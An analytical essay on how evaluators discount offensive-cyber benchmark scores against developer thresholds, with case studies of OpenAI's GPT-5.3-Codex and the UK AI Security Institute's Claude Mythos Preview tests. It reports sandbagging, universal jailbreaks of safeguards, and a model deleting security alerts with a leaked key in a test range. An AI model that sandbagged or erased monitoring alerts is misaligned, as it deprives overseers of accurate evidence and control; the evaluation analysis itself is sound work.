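# How frontier evaluators discount benchmark scores when judging offensive cyber capability

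## What offensive capability tests measure and what the thresholds ask

Offensive cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI developers and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute run them before a model's release. Most large developers have promised, in published safety frameworks, to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Someone then has to judge from the test results whether a model has reached that threshold.

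The judgement is hard because the tests and the thresholds describe different things. The most familiar test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle whose author plants a weakness in a small program or website and hides a secret string, the flag, behind it. The player solves the task by submitting the string. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI added that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level in its framework. But the definition of High in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns operations against "reasonably hardened targets", which roughly means real systems with current patches and working protections, rather than puzzles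 with flags and planted weaknesses.

A jump from 27% to 76% is clearly evidence about the model. How much it shows about the safety of a bank's network depends on the realism discount, which is how far the evaluator marks the score down because the test is easier than a real attack.

### What the tests contain

A CTF runs in an isolated environment with a clear measure of success, so it is easy to repeat and grade. The same features make it unlike a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body whose members include the main American developers, points out that the model is explicitly told to capture a particular flag. An intruder has to work out what is worth taking and where it is. Puzzle writers also tend to leave out irrelevant material, while most of the files on a company's server are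 irrelevant to any given attack. The player also knows that a weakness exists, which is a large hint. Some puzzles have published solutions, so a model that saw them in training may be remembering the answer, a problem evaluators call contamination.

The tests also don't penalize wrong guesses. Developers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In a hypothetical case, a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If each failed attempt also has a 50% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the intruder out for good, the chance of ever getting in falls to about one in three, even though the model is equally skilled.

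Exploit-writing benchmarks require the model to write something that triggers or exploits a flaw in real software. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI cites, uses vulnerabilities in real web applications, and CyberGym, which Anthropic cites, uses vulnerabilities from real projects on a larger scale. This answers the objection that the flaws are artificial, but the benchmarks leave out most of the rest of a real operation, including choosing the target, connecting to it, staying unnoticed, and doing something useful once inside. Some tests are even less like a real operation. For example, the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary bugs, among the cyber benchmarks its members cite.

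Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) attempts a multi-step attack. A builder can divide the network into segments, mix different kinds of machine and add security controls. The agent then has to scout, break in, gain higher privileges and move from one machine to the next. Longer attacks are harder to complete because errors compound. If an agent completes each step 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it will get through ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

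The same model can look strong on single tasks and weak on a range. Irregular, a security testing firm, reported in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Meta's model solved four of six hard or expert-level single tasks at least once. On the firm's scenario benchmark, the model did competent reconnaissance and sometimes gained initial access, but could not complete a full attack. Ranges usually have no defenders, though, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges and which is a large omission.

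Expert-led tests come in two forms. In a red-team exercise, security professionals probe the model by hand and follow up whatever looks promising, so they can find behaviour that fixed tasks would miss. The results depend on who the testers are and how long they have, and are hard to compare across models. In a controlled trial, often called an uplift study, one group attempts a security task with the model's help and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Unlike the automated tests, these trials measure how much the model helps a person, but the participants still work on tasks that someone has made safe to attempt.

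Better tests can shrink the realism discount, but some of it will remain as long as evaluators decline to attack real organisations. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems or real crises, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so after recent failures to contain models under test.

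### What the thresholds require

The table summarizes six developers' cyber thresholds as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them on 13 February 2026. The last column lists threshold terms that no benchmark score measures directly. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds or uses it.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Words no benchmark measures |
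|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating end-to-end operations against fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems; or devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
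| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Greatly strengthen or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, such as those using new zero-day chains, complex malware or large stealthy intrusions | "significantly", "sophisticated", "hard-to-detect" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | "sufficient", "severe" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Automatically compromise a corporate-scale network protected to best practice; automatically find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders patch them | "best-practice", "reliable" |
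| Microsoft, High | Help a low-to-medium-skilled person mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | "meaningful", "highly disruptive" |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enable well-resourced experts to carry out new strategies on hardened targets | "meaningful", "major", "hardened" |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person, beyond what public tools offer, to discover new high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | "material", "high-value" |

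Meta has a third cyber outcome, on large-scale fraud and scams, and Microsoft has two lower levels.

Developers revise these documents often. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restated the company's Critical definition as current. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the whole framework. OpenAI was still using the levels on 5 November, when it released a model rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

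The Google and Meta rows predate new versions of those companies' frameworks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, though not for cyber. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a major revision of the company's framework on 8 April. Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta judges whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Like adverbs in other thresholds, "substantially" has no measure attached. The Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon rows are also current only as of February.

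The term "hardened" matters most and has no agreed meaning. It might describe a fully patched server that nobody monitors, or a network with staff on duty around the clock and an alarm on every unusual login. A model could do well against one and fail against the other. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is limited consensus on security best practice, and that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift is "significant".

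The word "many" is just as vague. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of 1 September 2026, describes the company's Critical level in plain language as finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This version omits two conditions of the formal definition, that the exploits cover all severity levels and that the systems be critical. It keeps "many", and a reader of either text cannot tell whether five systems would be enough or five hundred are needed.

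Meta's first outcome comes closest to being testable, because it gives patching and multi-factor login as examples of the protection a target would have. A cyber range with those protections would at least resemble the conditions described in the threshold.

Most benchmarks run the model alone, but Amazon's threshold and most of Microsoft's concern a person who has the model's help, and Google DeepMind's also concerns uplift. The natural test of an uplift threshold is a controlled trial, and these are rare. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public documents on cyber evaluation, which it calls non-comprehensive, has more than forty entries, and only two include an uplift study, both from 2024. CSIS's commentary argues more generally that benchmarks show whether a model can complete a task, while the danger depends on how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm.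 That differs between a novice and a state agency that already has the staff and tools.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Idealised tasks overstate what a model could do in the field. They have no defenders, allow retries without penalty and give helpful instructions, all of which raise the score, and contamination raises it further. An evaluator who doesn't discount such a score may heavily restrict a model that could not have harmed a defended system. Those restrictions would deny access to defenders who would have used the model to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems.

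The opposite error is under-elicitation, testing that fails to bring out everything a model can do. The tester may write poor prompts, supply the wrong tools or stop the run too early, or the model may refuse tasks that a determined attacker would talk it into. OpenAI tries to limit this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest-capability settings. It also uses the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even so, the company treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after release. Meta says it assigns risk levels "with maximum elicitation in mind". Google accepts that other actors may work much harder to elicit a capability than Google does to assess it, and concludes that evaluations need to be conservative.

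A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI says it would either find a testing method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored.

An evaluator who underestimates a model in this way may release it to everyone at once with weak protections. The two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size.

### Why failing an easy test is more informative than passing it

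If a test is easier than a real attack in every respect, a model that could carry out the attack should pass the test. Testers can therefore conclude that a model that fails could not carry out the attack, provided that they got its best performance. Passing does not show that a model could carry out the attack, because the attack is harder than the test.

Some made-up figures show how lopsided this is. Suppose that, before testing, a model seems as likely as not to be capable of real attacks, and that a capable model passes an easy test 95% of the time while an incapable one passes 60% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 61%, while a fail cuts it to about 11%. If bad prompting or a small token budget halves both pass rates, a fail cuts the probability only to about 43%. The easy test is therefore decent at ruling out capability, but not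 when the model is under-elicited.

As models improve, even models that lack the capability of concern start passing the tests. Evaluators call a test saturated when nearly every new model passes it. A pass then provides almost no information, and there are few failures to learn from.

The argument is also weak where it says "in every respect", because real attackers choose their route. A model could fail a hard cryptography puzzle and still greatly help a criminal who writes convincing phishing messages and logs in with the stolen password. A failed CTF rules out only the attacks that need the skill it tests, and ruling out the rest would take a range of tests.

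OpenAI's procedure has the same asymmetry. Each automated test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below these scores, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. If the model exceeds them, the group can either declare the capability threshold crossed or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or an outside evaluation. OpenAI says the final determination reflects "holistic judgment". Google also expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

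The Frontier Model Forum's shared industry guidance does not fill this gap. The Forum advises developers to gather evidence from several evaluations, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would settle whether a model has reached a threshold. It also lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. Its strong indicators include discovering a new zero-day exploit, which is testable, but also attacking a hardened target autonomously, which for several developers is more or less the threshold itself.

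Evaluators may well have to rely on judgement here, and their judgement can be good, but outsiders can check it only if evaluators explain their reasoning. Meta partly addresses this by promising to disclose known issues that could hinder generalising from its safety tests to real-world risks, though a developer could keep that promise without saying how large the effect is.

Three questions therefore apply to any verdict based on these tests. Does the evaluator state the realism discount specifically enough for a reader to disagree with it? Is the discount a number, or only a remark that real attacks are harder? Is it based on real-world data, such as recorded intrusions or trials against defended networks, or on the evaluator's own judgment?

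## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: test limitations listed, High safeguards applied anyway

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to trigger the safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, says that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

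The realism discount therefore changed what OpenAI was willing to claim about the model, but not what it did.

### Three skills and a test for each

A model reaches High if it can automate either end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI looked at past incidents that did severe harm in either way and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery.

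This provides some real-world basis, because recorded attacks determined which skills OpenAI tests. But the card doesn't name the incidents or say how many there were, so outsiders can't look for a counterexample. The incidents also don't show what test score corresponds to the attackers' skill.

OpenAI then assigned one test to each skill and set an indicative threshold on each, which it calls a canary threshold.

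OpenAI measures a model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are public puzzles whose solutions chain at least two exploitation steps. OpenAI says these test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills". A model can do well on them without planning a campaign, deceiving an employee, disguising its activity or adapting to an opponent.

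OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench. The model gets a general goal, but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. The benchmark is limited to free and open-source web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less useful to an attacker than flaws in an operating system.

OpenAI uses its own Cyber Range to test end-to-end attacks. It says the scenarios don't yet represent a hardened target because they lack the defences and monitoring that could interrupt an intruder. They also contain less clutter than a network that people have worked on for years, which makes the right path easier to spot.

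The CTFs and CVE-Bench are both public, but OpenAI doesn't mention contamination as a limitation of either. It does discuss contamination for several of the biology tests in the same card.

OpenAI concludes from the limitations it does list that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It is not sufficient because the tests are easier than real attacks, but the claim that it is necessary needs a separate argument. CVE-Bench is also narrow, and a model that is mediocre at attacking web applications could still be excellent at attacking operating systems. This matters because OpenAI had already used a shortfall on CVE-Bench to keep models below High.

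### The earlier "not High" verdicts

The three-test rule first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025). That model fell short of the indicative thresholds on both the CTFs and CVE-Bench. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High, but it also recommended harder cyber tests and asked OpenAI to keep making sure that outside testers were eliciting its models' full capabilities.

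GPT-5.2 followed in December with the same verdict. In that model's card, OpenAI described High more concretely, as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assisting an intrusion is a much lower bar than automating one. The February card omits this description and gives only the framework's definition.

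GPT-5.2-Codex followed, also in December. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes it as the company's strongest model yet on the professional CTFs and reports that it solved 8 of the 11 range scenarios then in use. OpenAI still ruled out High because the CVE-Bench result lacked "sustained consistency". It considered a pattern of even occasional mistakes incompatible with attacks at scale.

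### The February scores

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three indicative thresholds. The table sets its results beside those of GPT-5.2-Codex, as OpenAI reports them.

| Test | Skill it stands for | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Solved at least once in 12 attempts | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
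| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Success rate of single attempts, 3 per task | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | End-to-end attacks | Solved at least once in 16 trials | 8 of 15 (53%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), shows the newer model ahead on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges by 77.6% to 67.4%, but the card published the same day shows the two models level. Perhaps the post counts single attempts and the card counts any success in twelve attempts, but neither document explains the difference.

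GPT-5.3-Codex made its only large gain on the cyber range, where it solved ten of the original eleven scenarios and two of the four harder ones OpenAI later added. GPT-5.2-Codex solved the same eight original scenarios as it had in December but none of the new four, so its score fell from 73% to 53%. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, which is a lenient standard. The section "Whether the discount offsets under-elicitation" covers how this affects the score.

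Two of the successes resembled real intrusions more than a CTF does. In the Binary Exploitation scenario, the model has to notice, without being told, that a server is running a modified program, then find a copy, take it apart to find the flaw, and exploit it. Earlier models managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In Medium Command and Control, the model has to direct a compromised machine over connections that keep failing, and OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model it has seen do so reliably.

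The failures matter just as much for a threshold that refers to hardened targets. One of the failed scenarios was EDR Evasion, named after endpoint detection and response, the software companies use to spot intruders on their machines. The model has to learn the network's detection rules and avoid setting off too many alarms, or the system temporarily locks it out. Of the fifteen scenarios, this one is probably the closest to a hardened target.

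In its first attempts at EDR Evasion, the model set off alerts. It then found a key that the scenario's builders had mistakenly left in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and took the flag. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model failed from then on, and the table records a fail. That is the right score for the skill the scenario was meant to test. But administrators of real networks also leave keys in logs, and a real intruder could use them. The recorded fail may therefore understate what the model could do on a poorly maintained network, even though the range as a whole is easier than a well-maintained network.

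### How much a three-point gap can show

OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, which CVE-Bench tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from GPT-5.2-Codex's 87%, and that improvement should explain why OpenAI treated the newer model as High. OpenAI describes the two models' performance as comparable, but also treats the newer model's slightly lower error rate as a potential indicator of High.

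OpenAI ran 34 tasks with three attempts at each, so each score is based on 102 attempts. The two percentages correspond to about 92 and 89 successes, a difference of three.

Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far it would typically move between one run of the test and another) is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 102 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 102) ≈ 0.045,

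or about 4.5 percentage points. The observed gap is two-thirds of that. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour at least a quarter of the time.

The attempts may well not be independent. If a model solves most tasks every time and fails a few every time, repeated runs would vary less than the formula suggests, and the gap could be real. But one task out of 34 is worth 2.9 points. The whole improvement could then come from a single web application that the newer model always breaks into and the older one never does, which would hardly count as a gain in operational consistency. OpenAI also left out 6 of the benchmark's 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems, and including them could easily have widened the gap or reversed it.

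The December reasoning has a further problem. If even occasional mistakes rule out High, they should have ruled it out for GPT-5.3-Codex too, which still failed about one attempt in ten on tasks that OpenAI's own experts consider relatively straightforward. It is hard to see why a failure rate of one in eight should rule out High if one in ten does not.

If anything, this casts doubt on the December decision rather than the February one. CVE-Bench was the test that separated the two models, but it can't reliably distinguish them. An evaluator who couldn't rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex therefore had little basis in CVE-Bench for ruling it out for GPT-5.2-Codex seven weeks earlier.

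### What else may have carried the decision

OpenAI seems to judge consistency on more than the CVE-Bench score, probably using the cyber range as well, since it says the range results suggest better "operational consistency". A rise from eight solved scenarios to twelve is also less likely to be luck than three more successful attempts out of 102, though fifteen scenarios is still a small sample.

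OpenAI also had evidence from real software. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open- and closed-source programs, and saw the model still making progress after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. This evidence bears on the second route to High much more directly than a CTF does. But OpenAI reports it in the card's safeguards section, gives no count or severity for the bugs, and doesn't cite it as a reason for the verdict.

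OpenAI's expectations probably mattered too. It says this was the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. In December, it was already evaluating each new model as though it could reach High, and by February it had spent months building the safeguards. Once those exist, treating a borderline model as High is much easier. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether this influenced anyone.

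Outsiders could settle some of these questions if they knew the pass marks for the cyber tests, but OpenAI has not published them in the cards for any of these models. It does publish one for a biology test, TroubleshootingBench, which involves fixing errors in laboratory protocols. The indicative threshold is 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve. Readers can dispute that number or the choice of experts, but not the unpublished cyber thresholds.

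Later results narrow the possible thresholds slightly. In its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI says that model also met every canary threshold, with 11 of 15 range scenarios and a lower CVE-Bench score than GPT-5.3-Codex. The range threshold is therefore no higher than 11 of 15. If the CVE-Bench threshold did not change between December and March, and 87% was the score that failed in December, the threshold must lie between 87% and 90%, or 90 to 91 successes in 102 attempts.

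The scores vary by several points by chance, so a pass mark in such a narrow window would be a strange basis for a decision. OpenAI may instead have moved the mark, or the Safety Advisory Group may treat it as one consideration among others. The framework allows for holistic judgment, so this would be legitimate. But "passed all thresholds" would then describe a judgment rather than a measurement, and OpenAI should say what went into it.

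### Irregular's results and its reading of "High"

Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and got less impressive results. The table gives the success rates Irregular measured on short, single tasks and its results on CyScenarioBench, its own benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI published these figures in successive system cards, and Irregular tested two of the models twice.

| Model and run | Network attacks | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion | CyScenarioBench challenges solved | OpenAI's verdict |
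|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% | Not reported | Not High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, first run | 100% | 83% | 73% | Not reported | Not High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, rerun | 100% | 80% | 53% | 1 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, first run | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, rerun | 68% | 75% | 52% | Not reported | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | Treated as High |
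| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | Treated as High |

(The single CyScenarioBench success for GPT-5.2 Thinking comes from the GPT-5.4 card, which doesn't say which run produced it.)

On these figures, GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than the GPT-5.2 Thinking rerun in any category. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls it "materially similar" to both GPT-5.2 models, neither of which OpenAI treated as High.

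Comparing the scores requires care because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tool with web search, but ran the older models in Irregular's software. The set-up can matter a lot, as GPT-5.2 Thinking's evasion score fell by 20 points between runs and GPT-5.2-Codex's network score fell by 11, though the selection of tasks may also have changed. In November, Irregular had found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better than GPT-5, while OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement. OpenAI said Irregular had not had time to make full use of compaction, which lets the model keep working after its memory window fills up.

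The CyScenarioBench result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, even though both concern nearly the same model doing nominally the same kind of work. OpenAI says the model "sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations" on its range, but Irregular says that on its scenarios the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" and could not adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

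Irregular's scenarios may be harder. Its limit of 1,000 tool calls per run may also have stopped the model too early, since the government testers saw it keep making progress for so long. OpenAI reports the zero in one sentence and doesn't say how it weighed that result. In November, when Irregular's results were evidence against a High classification, the card included Irregular's conclusion that they did not suggest the model could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

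If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench as its end-to-end test, GPT-5.3-Codex would presumably have failed a necessary condition and stayed below High. The verdict therefore depends on which imperfect simulation the evaluator picks and how much they discount its results. The next release makes OpenAI's caution look reasonable, since it suggests that if the safeguards came too early, it was not by much. A month later, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of Irregular's 11 scenarios, although its average success rate on them was only 11%.

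Irregular describes High as a "conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds may trigger, and says its results help put that posture in context. It thinks the model gives a notable boost to moderately skilled operators, and to experts on narrow subtasks, but that the skills transfer less well to operations where staying undetected is essential. It says the scores should be read as a measure of "assisted reasoning capability, not real-world attack effectiveness".

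On this reading, the High designation describes how OpenAI will handle the model and gives very little information about what the model can do to a defended network. This fits the card, where OpenAI says it is "treating" the model as High, but it fits the company's other statements less well. The launch post says OpenAI would "classify" the model as High. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes a post by chief executive Sam Altman calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Someone who read only Altman's post would think OpenAI had established that the model has High capability.

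Irregular is right about how OpenAI used the label, but this use makes the label less informative. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes High in the same words for a model that had completed several scenarios. A label that covers both a model that completed no scenarios and one that completed five of eleven is of little use to a network defender. This use is also in tension with the GPT-5.2 card, which counted meaningful help with complex intrusions as High. A notable boost for moderately skilled operators, which Irregular also found in the GPT-5.2 models, is at least a step toward that kind of help.

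### What treating the model as High changed

OpenAI applied its High safeguards despite the test limitations it listed. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used automated monitors to check conversations for dangerous cyber content. It tracked suspicious accounts and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. It also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, says that the monitors send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

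The safeguards would have been the same whether an evaluator thought the tests wildly unrealistic or only slightly so, provided the evaluator could not rule out High. This is sensible when nobody knows how much to discount the scores and a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also means that passing the three tests was enough to trigger the safeguards, so the "not sufficient" in OpenAI's rule has no practical effect.

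The safeguards were moderate. Logged-in users kept the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the protections across many requests, in about ten hours, though the jailbreak relied on repeated attempts. OpenAI's red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks. The company judged the remaining risk acceptable because other protections, such as account bans, would still apply.

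OpenAI was less cautious about other protections that the High label might have triggered. Its framework also calls for safeguards against a model with High cyber capability acting against its own developer, for example by sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them, and so of breaking a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it didn't look ambiguous to him.

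Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. Its tests of cyber capability were imperfect and it could not rule out High, so it acted as if the model had High capability. For long-range autonomy, it said that it had no robust tests and was relying on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It treated that lack of evidence as grounds for acting as if the model lacked the capability. Yet the model had just set a record on Terminal-Bench, and OpenAI credited it with "improved long-horizon autonomy" when discussing the range results. By the standard OpenAI applied to cyber capability, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before acting as if the model lacked it.

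## The UK AI Security Institute on Claude Mythos Preview: naming the kind of target a score supports

Network defenders could learn little from OpenAI's High label about which systems GPT-5.3-Codex could break into. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dealt with the same problem differently when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reported the model's scores without adjusting them and named the kind of network they were evidence about, so it did not have to decide how many points to deduct for an unrealistic test.

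### What Mythos Preview did in the tests

AISI sorts its capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to solve them, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The expert score below comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the approximate scores for the other levels from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

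| Level | Experience a task typically calls for | Tokens allowed per attempt | Mythos Preview's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 2.5 million | About 95% |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 2.5 million | About 85% |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 50 million | About 93% |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 50 million | 73% |

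The model did worse on apprentice tasks than on practitioner tasks, probably because AISI allowed it far fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on the apprentice tasks. The expert score may be based on very few tasks. Only eight tasks were at expert level in a 70-task subset that AISI used for a comparison in July, though its full suite has 96 tasks. Still, no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

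AISI regards even its expert CTFs as tests of isolated skills. To measure longer operations, it built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four segments. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that reuses data from the range, describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent has to scout the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

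Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The model finished this attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60% by Wilson's method. If AISI had run 100 attempts and seen 30 successes, the interval would have been about 22% to 40%.

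### From three successes to a kind of target

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone has already gained access to the network.

Each qualifier reflects a feature of the range. "Small" fits a network of about 20 machines. The network is "weakly defended" because it has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. It is "vulnerable" because AISI built a complete chain of weaknesses into it for the model to find. The access condition applies because the model starts inside the network.

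The word "vulnerable" makes this inference more careful than it may look, because it excludes a company that is small and careless but has no unbroken route from a receptionist's laptop to the customer database. An attacker who can try thousands of companies will still find some that are vulnerable.

The words "at least" make the statement a lower bound, which is sensible because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the section "Whether the discount offsets under-elicitation" covers such gains). The wide interval does little to weaken a lower bound, because a few genuine successes are enough to show that a model can do something. The interval would matter a great deal if AISI had claimed that the model does this reliably.

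AISI said it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

It would have been hard for AISI to give a discounted score instead. The size of the discount depends almost entirely on how often defenders notice an intruder, and AISI had no measurement of that, so a single discounted figure would have been a guess. To take made-up figures, if the model finishes the undefended range 30% of the time, and each of the 32 steps on a defended network carries a 1% chance of alerting someone who throws the intruder out for good, the success rate falls to about 22%. If the chance is 5% per step, it falls to about 6%.

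The drawback of AISI's approach is that its finding covers only small, weakly defended networks, while thresholds such as Meta's and OpenAI's involve better-protected targets. An evaluator applying either threshold still has to infer whether the model could succeed against those targets, which is the hardest part of the inference.

AISI also extrapolates to the named class of targets from one network that it designed itself. It has some real-world grounds for this, since it builds its ranges around weaknesses it says are common in practice, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. But it does not estimate how many British companies have networks like this, which a minister or an insurer would presumably want to know.

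The qualifiers are easy to drop. The Decoder left "small" and the need for prior access out of its headline. It also wrote "end-to-end", which suggests that the model broke in from outside.

### A failure that AISI did not count against the model

In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI did not report this as a limit on what the model could do to a power station or a factory.

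Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-style IT systems that an attacker must get through to reach the industrial controls. The test therefore gave little evidence about the model's ability to attack the controls themselves, and AISI declined to conclude that it was weak at attacking them.

A failure is evidence only against the skills the model got to try. When a range puts its stages in a fixed order, a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones. Evaluators can partly get around this by starting some runs further along, to test the later stages separately.

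AISI's caution looked justified in May, when AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had used the April failure to rule out attacks on industrial systems would have had to reverse that conclusion, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

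AISI was equally restrained about the success and didn't add industrial systems to the targets it says the model can attack. In July, when Claude Opus 5 captured three of Cooling Tower's five flags in its best attempts, AISI again drew "no strong conclusion" about industrial environments. This is consistent, but it leaves open what result on Cooling Tower would support a strong one.

### Higher scores, almost the same wording

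The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 finished it in 8 of 10, according to AISI findings quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

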